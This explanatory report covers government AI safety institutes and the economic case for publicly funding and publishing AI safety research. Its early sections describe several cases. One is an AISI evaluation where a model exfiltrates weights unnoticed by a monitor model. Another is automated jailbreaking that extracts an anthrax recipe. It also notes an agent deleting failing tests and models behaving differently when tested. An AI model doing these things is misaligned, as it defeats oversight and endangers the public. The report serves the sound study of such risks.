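# Public Funding and Open Publication of AI Safety Research by Government Institutes

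## Government AI institutes and the research they do

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or through their own behaviour, and how to prevent it. The companies that build these systems do much of the research. Since 2023, several governments have also paid for it, and some have hired their own researchers, in bodies that most of them first named AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it is the largest. Its American counterpart is a much smaller centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

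These institutes publish some of their research on commercial AI models. The rest goes to ministers, security agencies and the companies whose models they tested, so taxpayers can read only part of the research they fund.

### What the research looks like

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually something dangerous. One used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can complete it much faster. Most of the testing is more routine. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests, ranging from easy tasks to ones that need roughly an expert's skill. Automated tests are quick, which matters when a release date is near, but they often miss the upper limit of what a model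 can do. AISI therefore also has cyber specialists work with the model by hand to see how little human help it needs to finish a job. Another AISI test set has 50 tasks related to whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a model's trained parameters while doing a legitimate task, without alerting a second model that acts as a monitor. A high score on such a test is evidence that the model is able to do this, but not that it would try.

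Safeguard testing checks whether the protections a developer has built in, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, work. The New York Times described four AISI researchers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such findings to the developers, who try to fix the problem. The newspaper reported that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. Safeguard results are harder to publish than capability results, which mostly describe the state of the technology, because they reveal a defect in a specific company's product and a detailed account would show attackers how to exploit it.

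Alignment research aims to make AI models do what their developers and users intend. For example, an AI agent asked to make failing software tests pass might delete the tests, which technically follows the instruction but doesn't fix the code. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make this behaviour rarer, and for ways to check that it has stopped and isn't just hidden. This is hard to check because a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI also studies that possibility.

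Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model rather than its answers. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a pattern of activity inside one of the company's Claude models that accompanied mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. Researchers hope similar methods will one day reveal when a model is concealing something. This work requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders need either the developer's help or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

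### What sets an institute apart

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the bodies that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. They found that all three were technical bodies within government, with a mandate centred on the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. These features serve as a working definition of a government AI institute, although some bodies that work alongside these three don't quite fit it.

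Britain, at least, deliberately chose not to give its institute regulatory power. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that the institute (AISI) was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, pointed to the car industry, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. AISI can test models and publish some of the results, but it cannot prescribe standards, and it needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models. Whether that is still enough has become a political question in Britain. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation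 grow louder.

The European Union instead created the AI Office, which opened in early 2024 and regulates the whole AI market in the Union. The office also evaluates general-purpose models, represents the EU at meetings of the institutes, and has an AI safety unit that resembles an institute. Araujo and colleagues class the office as related to the first institutes but not as one of them. Because it is a regulator, what it can demand from companies is a poor guide to what AISI can demand.

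Academics at university laboratories mostly choose their own questions and build careers on publishing the answers, but they rarely see a model before its release, and they don't hold state secrets. Such secrets matter because judging a chatbot's advice on a chemical weapon requires knowing what good advice would look like. The British government argued in its 2023 paper that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. It also promised that the institute would focus on research that universities and industry could not or did not do.

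A company's safety team sees more of its model than anyone else does, but the team works for the company that sells the model. According to the same paper, companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems internally, without a common standard, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, told The New York Times, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

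The separation from industry is not complete, though. In its research agenda, AISI lists being an "independent technical partner to labs" among its routes to impact, and "independent" and "partner" are slightly in tension. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined. Araujo and colleagues reported concern among analysts that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Accounts also differ on how much access this closeness provides. AISI claims privileged access to how companies develop their models, while The New York Times reported that its researchers get no information about how the top models are trained.

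### How the institutes began, and their changing names

The model for government AI safety institutes came from Britain. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. His government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April of that year and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan established one in February 2024.

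In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched a forum in San Francisco called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In their mission statement, the members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They also planned to share research findings and the results of domestic tests "as appropriate", which lets each government decide what to withhold.

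Within about a year the British institute, the American institute and the network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, in which the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Biased outputs and discrimination had been among the evaluation priorities of 2023. The government also added a team on criminal misuse and tied the institute more closely to the security services. AISI kept its work on persuasion and on society's resilience, so its agenda was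 narrowed rather than replaced. In mid-2026 it still described itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That September, however, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The United States made a deeper change to its AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. The centre would still test models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess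 the AI systems of foreign adversaries, serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last two duties will make it harder for the centre to look impartial when it reports on an American company's model.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators.

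The second American renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, followed President Trump's order in late September 2026 that federal agencies replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. This invites confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. NIST's own page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the Associated Press used the same name in a report that WSOC-TV carried on 30 November 2026. Apart from the vocabulary, the page's list of tasks is almost word for word the one from June 2025. The centre is allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's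 allocation, and as of early November it had no permanent leader.

### Paying for research, doing it and publishing it

A government can decide separately whether to pay for research, whether to have its own employees do it, and whether to publish the results, but people who argue about these institutes often conflate the three decisions.

Sometimes one government funds the research, employs the researchers, and publishes the findings openly, as happened when AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

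AISI also does publicly funded work that it does not publish. Its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on "dual-use science", the scientific abilities of AI systems that could help a weapon-maker as well as a doctor, and it says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. "Stopped publishing" somewhat overstates the change, since the centre's page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, NIST also invited public comment on draft guidance for testing how much AI adds to what a person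 can do. But that guidance covers how to test models and does not supply the kind of findings about particular models that Congress was asking about.

Privately funded research can likewise be open or closed. Anthropic funded and published the Golden Gate Bridge study, so a competitor or a student could learn from it for free. Private money also funded the internal company evaluations that the British government could not verify in 2023.

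The organization that pays for research is also not always the one that does it. AISI has more than £15 million to give in grants, much of which pays people outside government to do the research. Private companies, in turn, contribute to government research. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support a new British government biosecurity laboratory, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

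An institute's conclusions can also become public through politicians, who decide how much to pass on. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

The decisions to fund safety research, do it inside government, and publish it should be considered separately, because an argument for one may not support the others, or may even count against them. If companies spend too little on safety research, that is a reason for the state to pay for it, but the state could pay universities to do it. The best reason for doing the work inside government is that some of it requires secret knowledge, which is also a reason not to publish it.

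Three questions remain. Should the state pay for AI safety research when the companies are rich and have their own reasons to care about safety? If so, should the results be free to everyone, including the companies' competitors and people who might misuse them? And can an institute that relies on a company's cooperation to see an unreleased model publish something about it that the company would have kept to itself?

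## Why companies pay for too little safety research

The economic case for publicly funding AI safety research is that companies pay for some of it, but too little. Economists worked out the reasoning for science in general, mostly in three papers published between 1954 and 1962.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Any number of people can use the same research finding without using it up, so economists call it a non-rival good. A non-rival good is also a public good if it is hard to keep people from using it. A published method for checking whether a model conceals its abilities is a public good, while an unpublished one is only non-rival, because its owner can keep others from using it.

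Paul Samuelson gave the rule for how much of a public good a society should have in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). The paper took up just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*. In its simplest form the rule is:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or what one more unit of the good is worth to them. The sum runs over all n people, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that unit costs to produce. Everyone gets the same unit of a public good at once, so their benefits have to be added together before they are compared with the cost, whereas a baker only has to compare the cost of a loaf with its value to one eater. As long as the sum is larger than the cost, society should produce more, because each person could pay slightly less than the extra unit is worth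 to them and together they would still cover its cost.

The proof is short. A set of lecture notes, *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017), has a version with two people, who consume private goods x₁ and x₂ and share a public good G. The problem is to make the first person's utility U₁(x₁, G) as high as possible without letting the second person's fall below a fixed level, and without using more than the economy can produce. The solution satisfies:

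(∂U₁/∂G)/(∂U₁/∂x₁) + (∂U₂/∂G)/(∂U₂/∂x₂) = (∂F/∂G)/(∂F/∂x)

F describes what the economy can produce. Each fraction on the left is the amount of private goods that one person would give up for a little more of G, and the fraction on the right is the amount the economy must give up to produce it. Measured in money, these are the marginal benefits and the marginal cost.

The rule assumes that taxes don't distort people's choices, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993). Real taxes do, for instance by discouraging work, so a pound of public spending usually costs the economy more than a pound. A project whose benefits barely exceed its costs may therefore not be worth funding from taxes.

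Richard Nelson applied similar logic to science in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company deciding whether to fund a project compares the cost with its own gain. If the results also help people who paid nothing, that benefit is a spillover, and the company has no financial reason to count it. It stops funding research when further work would cost more than its private return, even if the social return, the gain to everyone, would justify continuing. In *Promoting Research and Development*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke gives the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits that followed from their discovery of the structure of DNA.

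Stronger property rights would let discoverers charge for what they find, but they can't fully solve the problem, as Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Passing on a discovery costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is zero. At that price, though, nobody has a financial incentive to make the discovery. Patents and secrecy restore the incentive by stopping some people from using the knowledge, which wastes part of its value.

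A patent can't capture all the value of a discovery. Arrow gave the example of costly tests showing that a metal resists heat. In theory, everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer. So should any inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals, and everyone who benefits from that inventor's results. No court could administer such a system. Selling the information directly is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A lab that tried to sell a safety technique to a rival would face the same problem.

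Arrow added that research is risky and that companies can't insure against its failure, since a researcher with a guaranteed payout would have less reason to try to succeed. He expected private companies to underinvest in research generally, and most of all in basic research, which is mainly used as an input to more research. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998), the value of such inputs may grow as knowledge accumulates, because each new idea can be combined with a larger stock of old ones.

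All of this is theory, but the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure the gap for American companies in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). This is difficult because one company's research helps others that work on similar technology but hurts competitors by taking their customers. A company profits from winning a rival's customers even when society gains little from the switch, so in principle companies could do too much research rather than too little.

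Bloom and his colleagues separated knowledge spillovers from losses to rivals by measuring how close companies were in the technologies they patented and the markets they sold in. They used changes in federal and state tax credits for research to estimate cause and effect. The spillovers were much larger than the losses to rivals. They estimated the social return at about 55 per cent and the private return at about 21 per cent. They also found that smaller companies' research had lower social returns, because more of it was in technological niches where few others worked. The study is not about AI safety, but it is good evidence that the social return on corporate research in general is much higher than the private return.

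### Three labs and one project

Suppose a research project costs 10, and its results would be worth 4 to each of three AI labs and 30 to the public. No lab will pay for the project alone, since it would spend 10 to gain 4. But the labs would gain 12 between them, so they could form a consortium and split the cost, each paying about 3.3 for results worth 4.

Now suppose the project costs 15. The consortium declines because its members would gain only 12, although the total benefit is 42. The public loses a benefit worth 30, even though no lab has made a mistake.

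At a cost of 10, the consortium is more stable than it looks. Two labs would gain only 8 between them, so they can't fund the project without the third, and each lab knows that the project will fail if it leaves. A cheaper project can be harder to organise. If the cost fell to 7, any two labs could fund it, so each of the three would have a reason to stay out and let the others pay.

A government could in principle get the project that costs 15 funded by adding slightly more than 3 to the labs' 12. In practice, each lab would be tempted to claim that it valued the results at less than 4 so that it could pay less. If the government paid for all of the project that costs 10, it might only replace money the labs would have spent anyway.

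I didn't invent the logic, and only the numbers would change from case to case. The public's 30 matters most.

### Harm to people outside the market

Much of the outside benefit of most corporate research goes to customers, and a company can recover some of it by charging them more. Safety research often protects people who have never dealt with the company. If a chatbot helps someone engineer a disease, most of the victims will be neither users nor shareholders, and they have no way to pay for protection in advance.

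Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, but only up to what the company owns. American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion could lose at most a tenth of that, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, as an extreme version of this problem, because few if any parties could be held to account afterwards.

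### What it is worth to avoid a small risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, tries to estimate what reducing the risk is worth to the public. If a life is valued at the same $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent and cost the United States nearly 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

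In the model, a representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Without any spending it is 1 per cent. Half of it can't be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Future generations count for nothing. The best level of spending satisfies:

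s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's rough lower bounds for η, δ and V are 0.01, 1 per cent and 180, which give spending of 1.8 per cent of GDP. Solving the full model gives much higher figures.

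| Assumption | Best spending in Jones's model, per cent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 1 | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk rather than half, the best level in the model would be zero.

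Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 30,000 times the American testing centre's allocation.

However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts the lost consumption once, although people would give it up every year for a decade. If the loss is counted every year, the baseline assumptions justify no spending at all, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

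That would defeat the case for spending a tenth of the economy, but not the case for a research budget. A $1 billion programme costs about $3 per American. At $10 million a life, it is worth the money if it lowers each person's risk of death by three in ten million, or about one part in 33,000 of a 1 per cent risk. To achieve that, research would have to be about two and a half times as effective per dollar as Jones's baseline, which is a midpoint he chose rather than measured. It seems plausible that the first billion dollars, if well spent, could beat that baseline, but nobody has shown this.

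Such figures also call for caution for a more general reason. Nelson wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) that neither he nor Arrow had properly understood the problem with treating the uncertainties of research as neat probability distributions. Often the people involved don't imagine the path that events will take. A simulation that draws the chance of extinction evenly from between 0 and 2 per cent has the same weakness.

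### Could the companies solve this themselves?

Some safety research makes a product better, so companies have good reason to fund it. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes failing tests, for example. Companies sometimes also pay for basic research. The transistor came out of Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)*, which summarises a paper by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, reports that established firms are more likely to fund basic research because they can plan further ahead, and that some of their basic research began by accident in applied projects.

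This is a good objection, and it means that much alignment research doesn't obviously need public money. But the market rewards only the safety that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) finds that market forces give companies a fairly strong incentive to prevent accidents that hurt a product's users, but a much weaker one to prevent catastrophes that hurt everyone else. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist doesn't make it a better assistant, and a bad result might delay its release.

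Some safety research also improves performance, which creates a different problem. Better interpretability, for example, could help people oversee a model but also help them build a more powerful and riskier one. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several other institutions. They think some safety work can be separated from capabilities, including tools for detecting harmful content, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms. Companies have the weakest commercial reasons to pay for this work, and a government that funds it runs less risk of subsidising the AI race.

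The leading AI labs are likely to do some research jointly, so a consortium like the one in the example is plausible. There are only a few of them, so they can agree to share costs more easily than thousands of farmers can agree to fund a research station. They also have a common interest in avoiding a disaster, since an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. But even a perfect consortium would count only the labs' own benefits, so it would still turn down the project that costs 15. The labs are also competing to build better models. Jones described this competition to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change little, and that it might as well race if it is safer than its rivals.

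Liability could in theory correct this calculation. If the labs had to pay for all the harm their models caused, the public's 30 would become theirs, and the consortium would fund the project without a subsidy. This may work reasonably well for ordinary accidents, but for catastrophes it fails when the damages exceed the company's assets.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around that limit. When an AI system causes a small harm correlated with a much larger, uninsurable one, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. A company would then pay for near misses while it still had money. In the 2024 paper, Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. Suitable near misses might also be rare, and juries would have to guess how likely the disaster had been. If their guesses varied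 widely, a company might benefit more from spending on lawyers than on safety.

Insurance could help by making companies pay before anything goes wrong. An insurer that expects to cover the losses has a reason to inspect its clients, charge careless ones more and even fund safety research. But insurance also weakens the client's own caution, as Arrow observed of fire insurance. Trout's 2025 article cites insurers in other industries that enforced safety codes and spread best practice, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout concludes that insurance could work for the largest AI developers if the government required them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they owned jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

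The 2024 proposal goes further and makes the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on a panel of experts' estimate of its risk. The fees would help pay for safety research chosen through a matching scheme called quadratic financing, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three labs give 1 each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, of which the government supplies 6, but if a single lab gives 3, the government adds nothing. The formula favors projects that several labs find useful. It would not by itself account for the benefit to people who don't contribute, so the fee has to charge the labs for the risk to the public.

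The scheme is ingenious, but, as Trout acknowledges, there is little evidence that it would work. It also requires someone to be able to estimate the risk. Ordinary insurance has the same problem, because an insurer can't charge dangerous labs more unless it can tell which labs are dangerous. Research on how to test models would make both kinds of insurance work better, so liability and insurance are poor substitutes for funding that research.

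### Free-riding between governments

The same argument applies to governments. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so if the benefits of a safety finding are spread evenly, more than 99 per cent go to people who don't pay British taxes. A government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would spend too little on safety research, just as a company does. Blomquist and colleagues add that rivalry makes this worse, since a state may hesitate to spend on safety if it fears a competitor will spend the same money on offensive AI or economic advantage.

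But one country may gain enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A billion-dollar programme would cost the United States about $3 per citizen, and might well be worth it even if every other country used the results for free. Research is well suited to funding by one country, because a technique discovered there can help everyone. It is harder to rely on one country to apply the technique, since a single careless developer elsewhere could still cause a disaster that crosses borders.

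Blomquist and colleagues question whether AI safety should be called a global public good. Safety research needs computing power and skilled people, which are scarce, so one group's use leaves less for others. A government or company can also keep safety tools to itself, even when everyone would benefit from safety. They also worry that the label could spread responsibility so widely that the leading companies and states escape theirs, and that companies might invest less if others expected them to give their results away. Poorer countries could see common safety requirements as limits on their development imposed by the countries that already have advanced AI.

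The worry about responsibility is the most relevant to public funding, because it seems odd to ask taxpayers to pay for research into dangers that rich companies are creating. The public-good argument is only that someone has to pay for more research than the companies would choose to, so the money doesn't have to come from general taxation. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. The companies would then pay for much of the research without choosing the questions.

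### Which research needs public money most

The case for public funding is weakest for work that makes a model more reliable for its users. It is only moderate for problems that threaten all the labs' profits, because the labs have some reason to tackle these together. It is strong for tests of whether models could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, and for methods of detecting a model that behaves well only while it is being watched. Such work brings in few customers, rivals can use the results, and much of the harm it might prevent would fall on people whom no company could compensate. The case is also good for basic research on how models work internally, though some of it will help companies improve their products.

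Even if companies spend too little on safety research, it doesn't follow that a government would spend well. Arrow's colleague Charles Hitch argued that governments are biased against risky research and centralise too much of it. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews several serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but finds that the evidence still favours a general presumption for such support. Nelson came to think that "market failure" was a distorting way to explain why universities and public laboratories exist, because the term covers what companies do badly but not what the alternatives do well. His 1959 paper had given one positive reason for valuing these institutions, because they are much more used to making their findings fully public.

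Arrow also admitted that it is hard to decide how much a government should spend. In principle it should fund research until another pound would do more good elsewhere, but nobody can know in advance when that is. He thought the most a government could hope for was to estimate future returns from past ones, raising the budget if past research had beaten the general rate of return and cutting it if not. He cited Zvi Griliches's 1958 study of the returns to hybrid corn research as an encouraging example.

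## What public agricultural research has returned

Arrow took his encouraging example from farming, where economists have unusually good data on what public research returns. A typical farm is too small to run its own research, so public bodies have done much of it for more than a century. In the United States these are mainly the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the experiment stations, research centres that usually belong to a state university. They kept records of their spending, and farm output is measured in standard units, such as bushels and gallons, with known prices.

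Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, recalled how he came to the subject. USDA statistics showed farm output growing much faster than the land, labour and machinery used to produce it. His teacher, Theodore Schultz, credited public research with the whole difference.

The growth in American farm productivity is well established. Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2010) found in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* that farm output in 2002 was 2.6 times its 1949 level, although farmers used slightly fewer inputs overall. It is much harder to say how much of this growth came from research, whose research it was, and how long the research took to have an effect. No government agency publishes a long enough series of research spending figures, so the team reconstructed each state's spending back to 1890 from old official documents.

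### From spending to a return

The simplest estimate suits a single invention, such as a new seed. Griliches multiplied three numbers:

yearly benefit = k × P × Q

Here P is the price of a bushel, Q is the quantity farmers grow, and k is the fall in the cost of growing a bushel, as a share of P. If a new seed cuts that cost by 10 per cent of the price, and the crop is worth $2 billion a year, the seed is worth about $200 million a year. Farmers keep part of this, and consumers get the rest through lower prices.

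A whole research system needs a statistical model, because thousands of projects affect farms at once. Alston, Andersen and their colleagues built one for the 48 contiguous states. They first turned each state's past spending into a stock of knowledge:

Sₜ = b₀Rₜ + b₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + b₅₀Rₜ₋₅₀

Rₜ is what the state spent in year t on research and on extension, the advisory service that brings results to farmers. The weights b₀ to b₅₀ add up to 1 and describe the research lag, the delay between spending and its effects. Spending has little effect at first, because scientists need time to discover something and farmers need time to adopt it. The effect then grows, peaks, and fades as newer discoveries replace the old ones. Alston, Pardey and colleagues report in their review of the field, *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, that the effect of American research peaked after 24 years and had mostly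 faded after 40.

Each state also got a second stock, made up of research by other states and the USDA. The team weighted this outside research by how similar the two places' farm output was, since dairy research in New York is more useful to Minnesota's dairy farmers than to orange growers. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of each product in two states' output, the weight is:

ω = Σf₁f₂ / √(Σf₁² × Σf₂²)

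The weight is 1 for two states that produce only milk, 0 for a milk state and an orange state, and about 0.71 for a milk state and a state that produces half milk and half oranges by value.

The two stocks then go into an equation for productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs combined:

ln(productivity) = a + β₁ ln(own stock) + β₂ ln(outside stock) + β₃ ln(weather) + error

β₁ is roughly the percentage by which productivity rises when the state's own stock grows by 1 per cent. If it were 0.2, a 1 per cent larger stock would raise productivity by 0.2 per cent, which is worth about $20 million a year in a state whose farms produce $10 billion. To get a return, the economist adds one dollar of spending in a single year, follows it through the weights, and values the extra output in every later year. Later benefits count for less, at a discount rate that reflects what the money could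 have earned elsewhere.

The weights are the weakest part of the calculation. Research budgets tend to change gradually, so economists can't easily separate the effect of spending 15 years ago from that of spending 25 years ago. Griliches advised them to assume a plausible shape for the lag and not to expect answers to "such fine questions" from the data. But the assumption matters a lot, because a short lag makes the benefits seem to arrive sooner. In the review by Alston and colleagues, the median return was 56 per cent a year among estimates that assumed a lag of ten years or less, and 19 per cent among those that assumed a finite lag of more than 40 years. Until recently, economists commonly assumed lags of less than 20 years.

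### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more than the varieties farmers grew before. Griliches (1958) compared its benefits with the cost of the public and private research behind it. He found that each dollar of research brought society about $7 a year for ever, a return of 700 per cent a year. At the economist Martin Bailey's suggestion, he also computed an internal rate of return (IRR), the discount rate at which benefits equal costs, and got 35 to 40 per cent. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2019), in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*, recount both figures and a third, that the benefits were about 150 times the costs at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

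The estimates of 700 per cent and 40 per cent for the same research differ because they apply different interest rates to the early spending, which began decades before most of the benefits arrived. The 40 per cent figure is the IRR, the interest rate at which the benefits just cover the costs. At that rate, a dollar spent in 1910 would have grown into a debt of $2,300 by 1933. "This does not seem very sensible to me," Griliches wrote. He preferred to use the rate the dollar could have earned in another public investment. At 10 per cent, it would have grown to only about $9.

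Hybrid corn was an exceptional success, so these figures don't represent agricultural research in general. It is also an odd example to use in arguing for public funding, because farmers have to buy hybrid seed again for each planting, which lets a seed company charge for its work every year. OTA's *Financing, Organizing, and Managing the Agricultural Research Portfolio*, a 1995 report from the research office of the US Congress, lists hybrid corn among the inventions whose benefits the inventor can mostly capture. A farmer who buys improved wheat can replant part of the harvest without paying the breeder again, so by the reasoning in the previous section, wheat needed public money more.

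*The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, published in Monthly Review, is more hostile. It calls the supposedly pure social benefits a myth and describes hybrid seed as a means for capital to take control of corn growing. Before 1910, farmers had improved the crop themselves by saving the best ears. This is a serious objection to the idea that everyone gained, but it doesn't show that the total benefit was small.

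### Benefits that cross borders

In the broader study of the 48 states, an extra dollar spent on a state's research and extension produced on average $21 of benefits within the state and $32 across the country, at a discount rate of 3 per cent after inflation. About a third of the benefits therefore went to other states; for states in the Northeast, the share was about half. Benefits within the state ranged from about $2 to $58 per dollar, and the lowest were mostly in states with small, shrinking farm sectors. The USDA's own laboratories returned about $18 per dollar.

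Spillovers can explain only part of why states spend too little. Even counting only the benefits to a state's own residents, each extra dollar would return $21, so the legislature should have kept spending until the return was much smaller. Perhaps politicians won't wait 24 years for results or don't believe the estimates. Alston and colleagues suspect that the very high returns in some studies have damaged the case for public support.

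Kantor and Whalley's *Research Proximity and Productivity* (2019) uses a method that depends less on assumptions about lags. The United States opened its experiment stations in the late nineteenth century at colleges that already existed, so the stations are less likely to have gone to places where farming was about to improve. Being close to a new station affected the productivity of farmland for about 20 years. The effect then declined and has largely disappeared.

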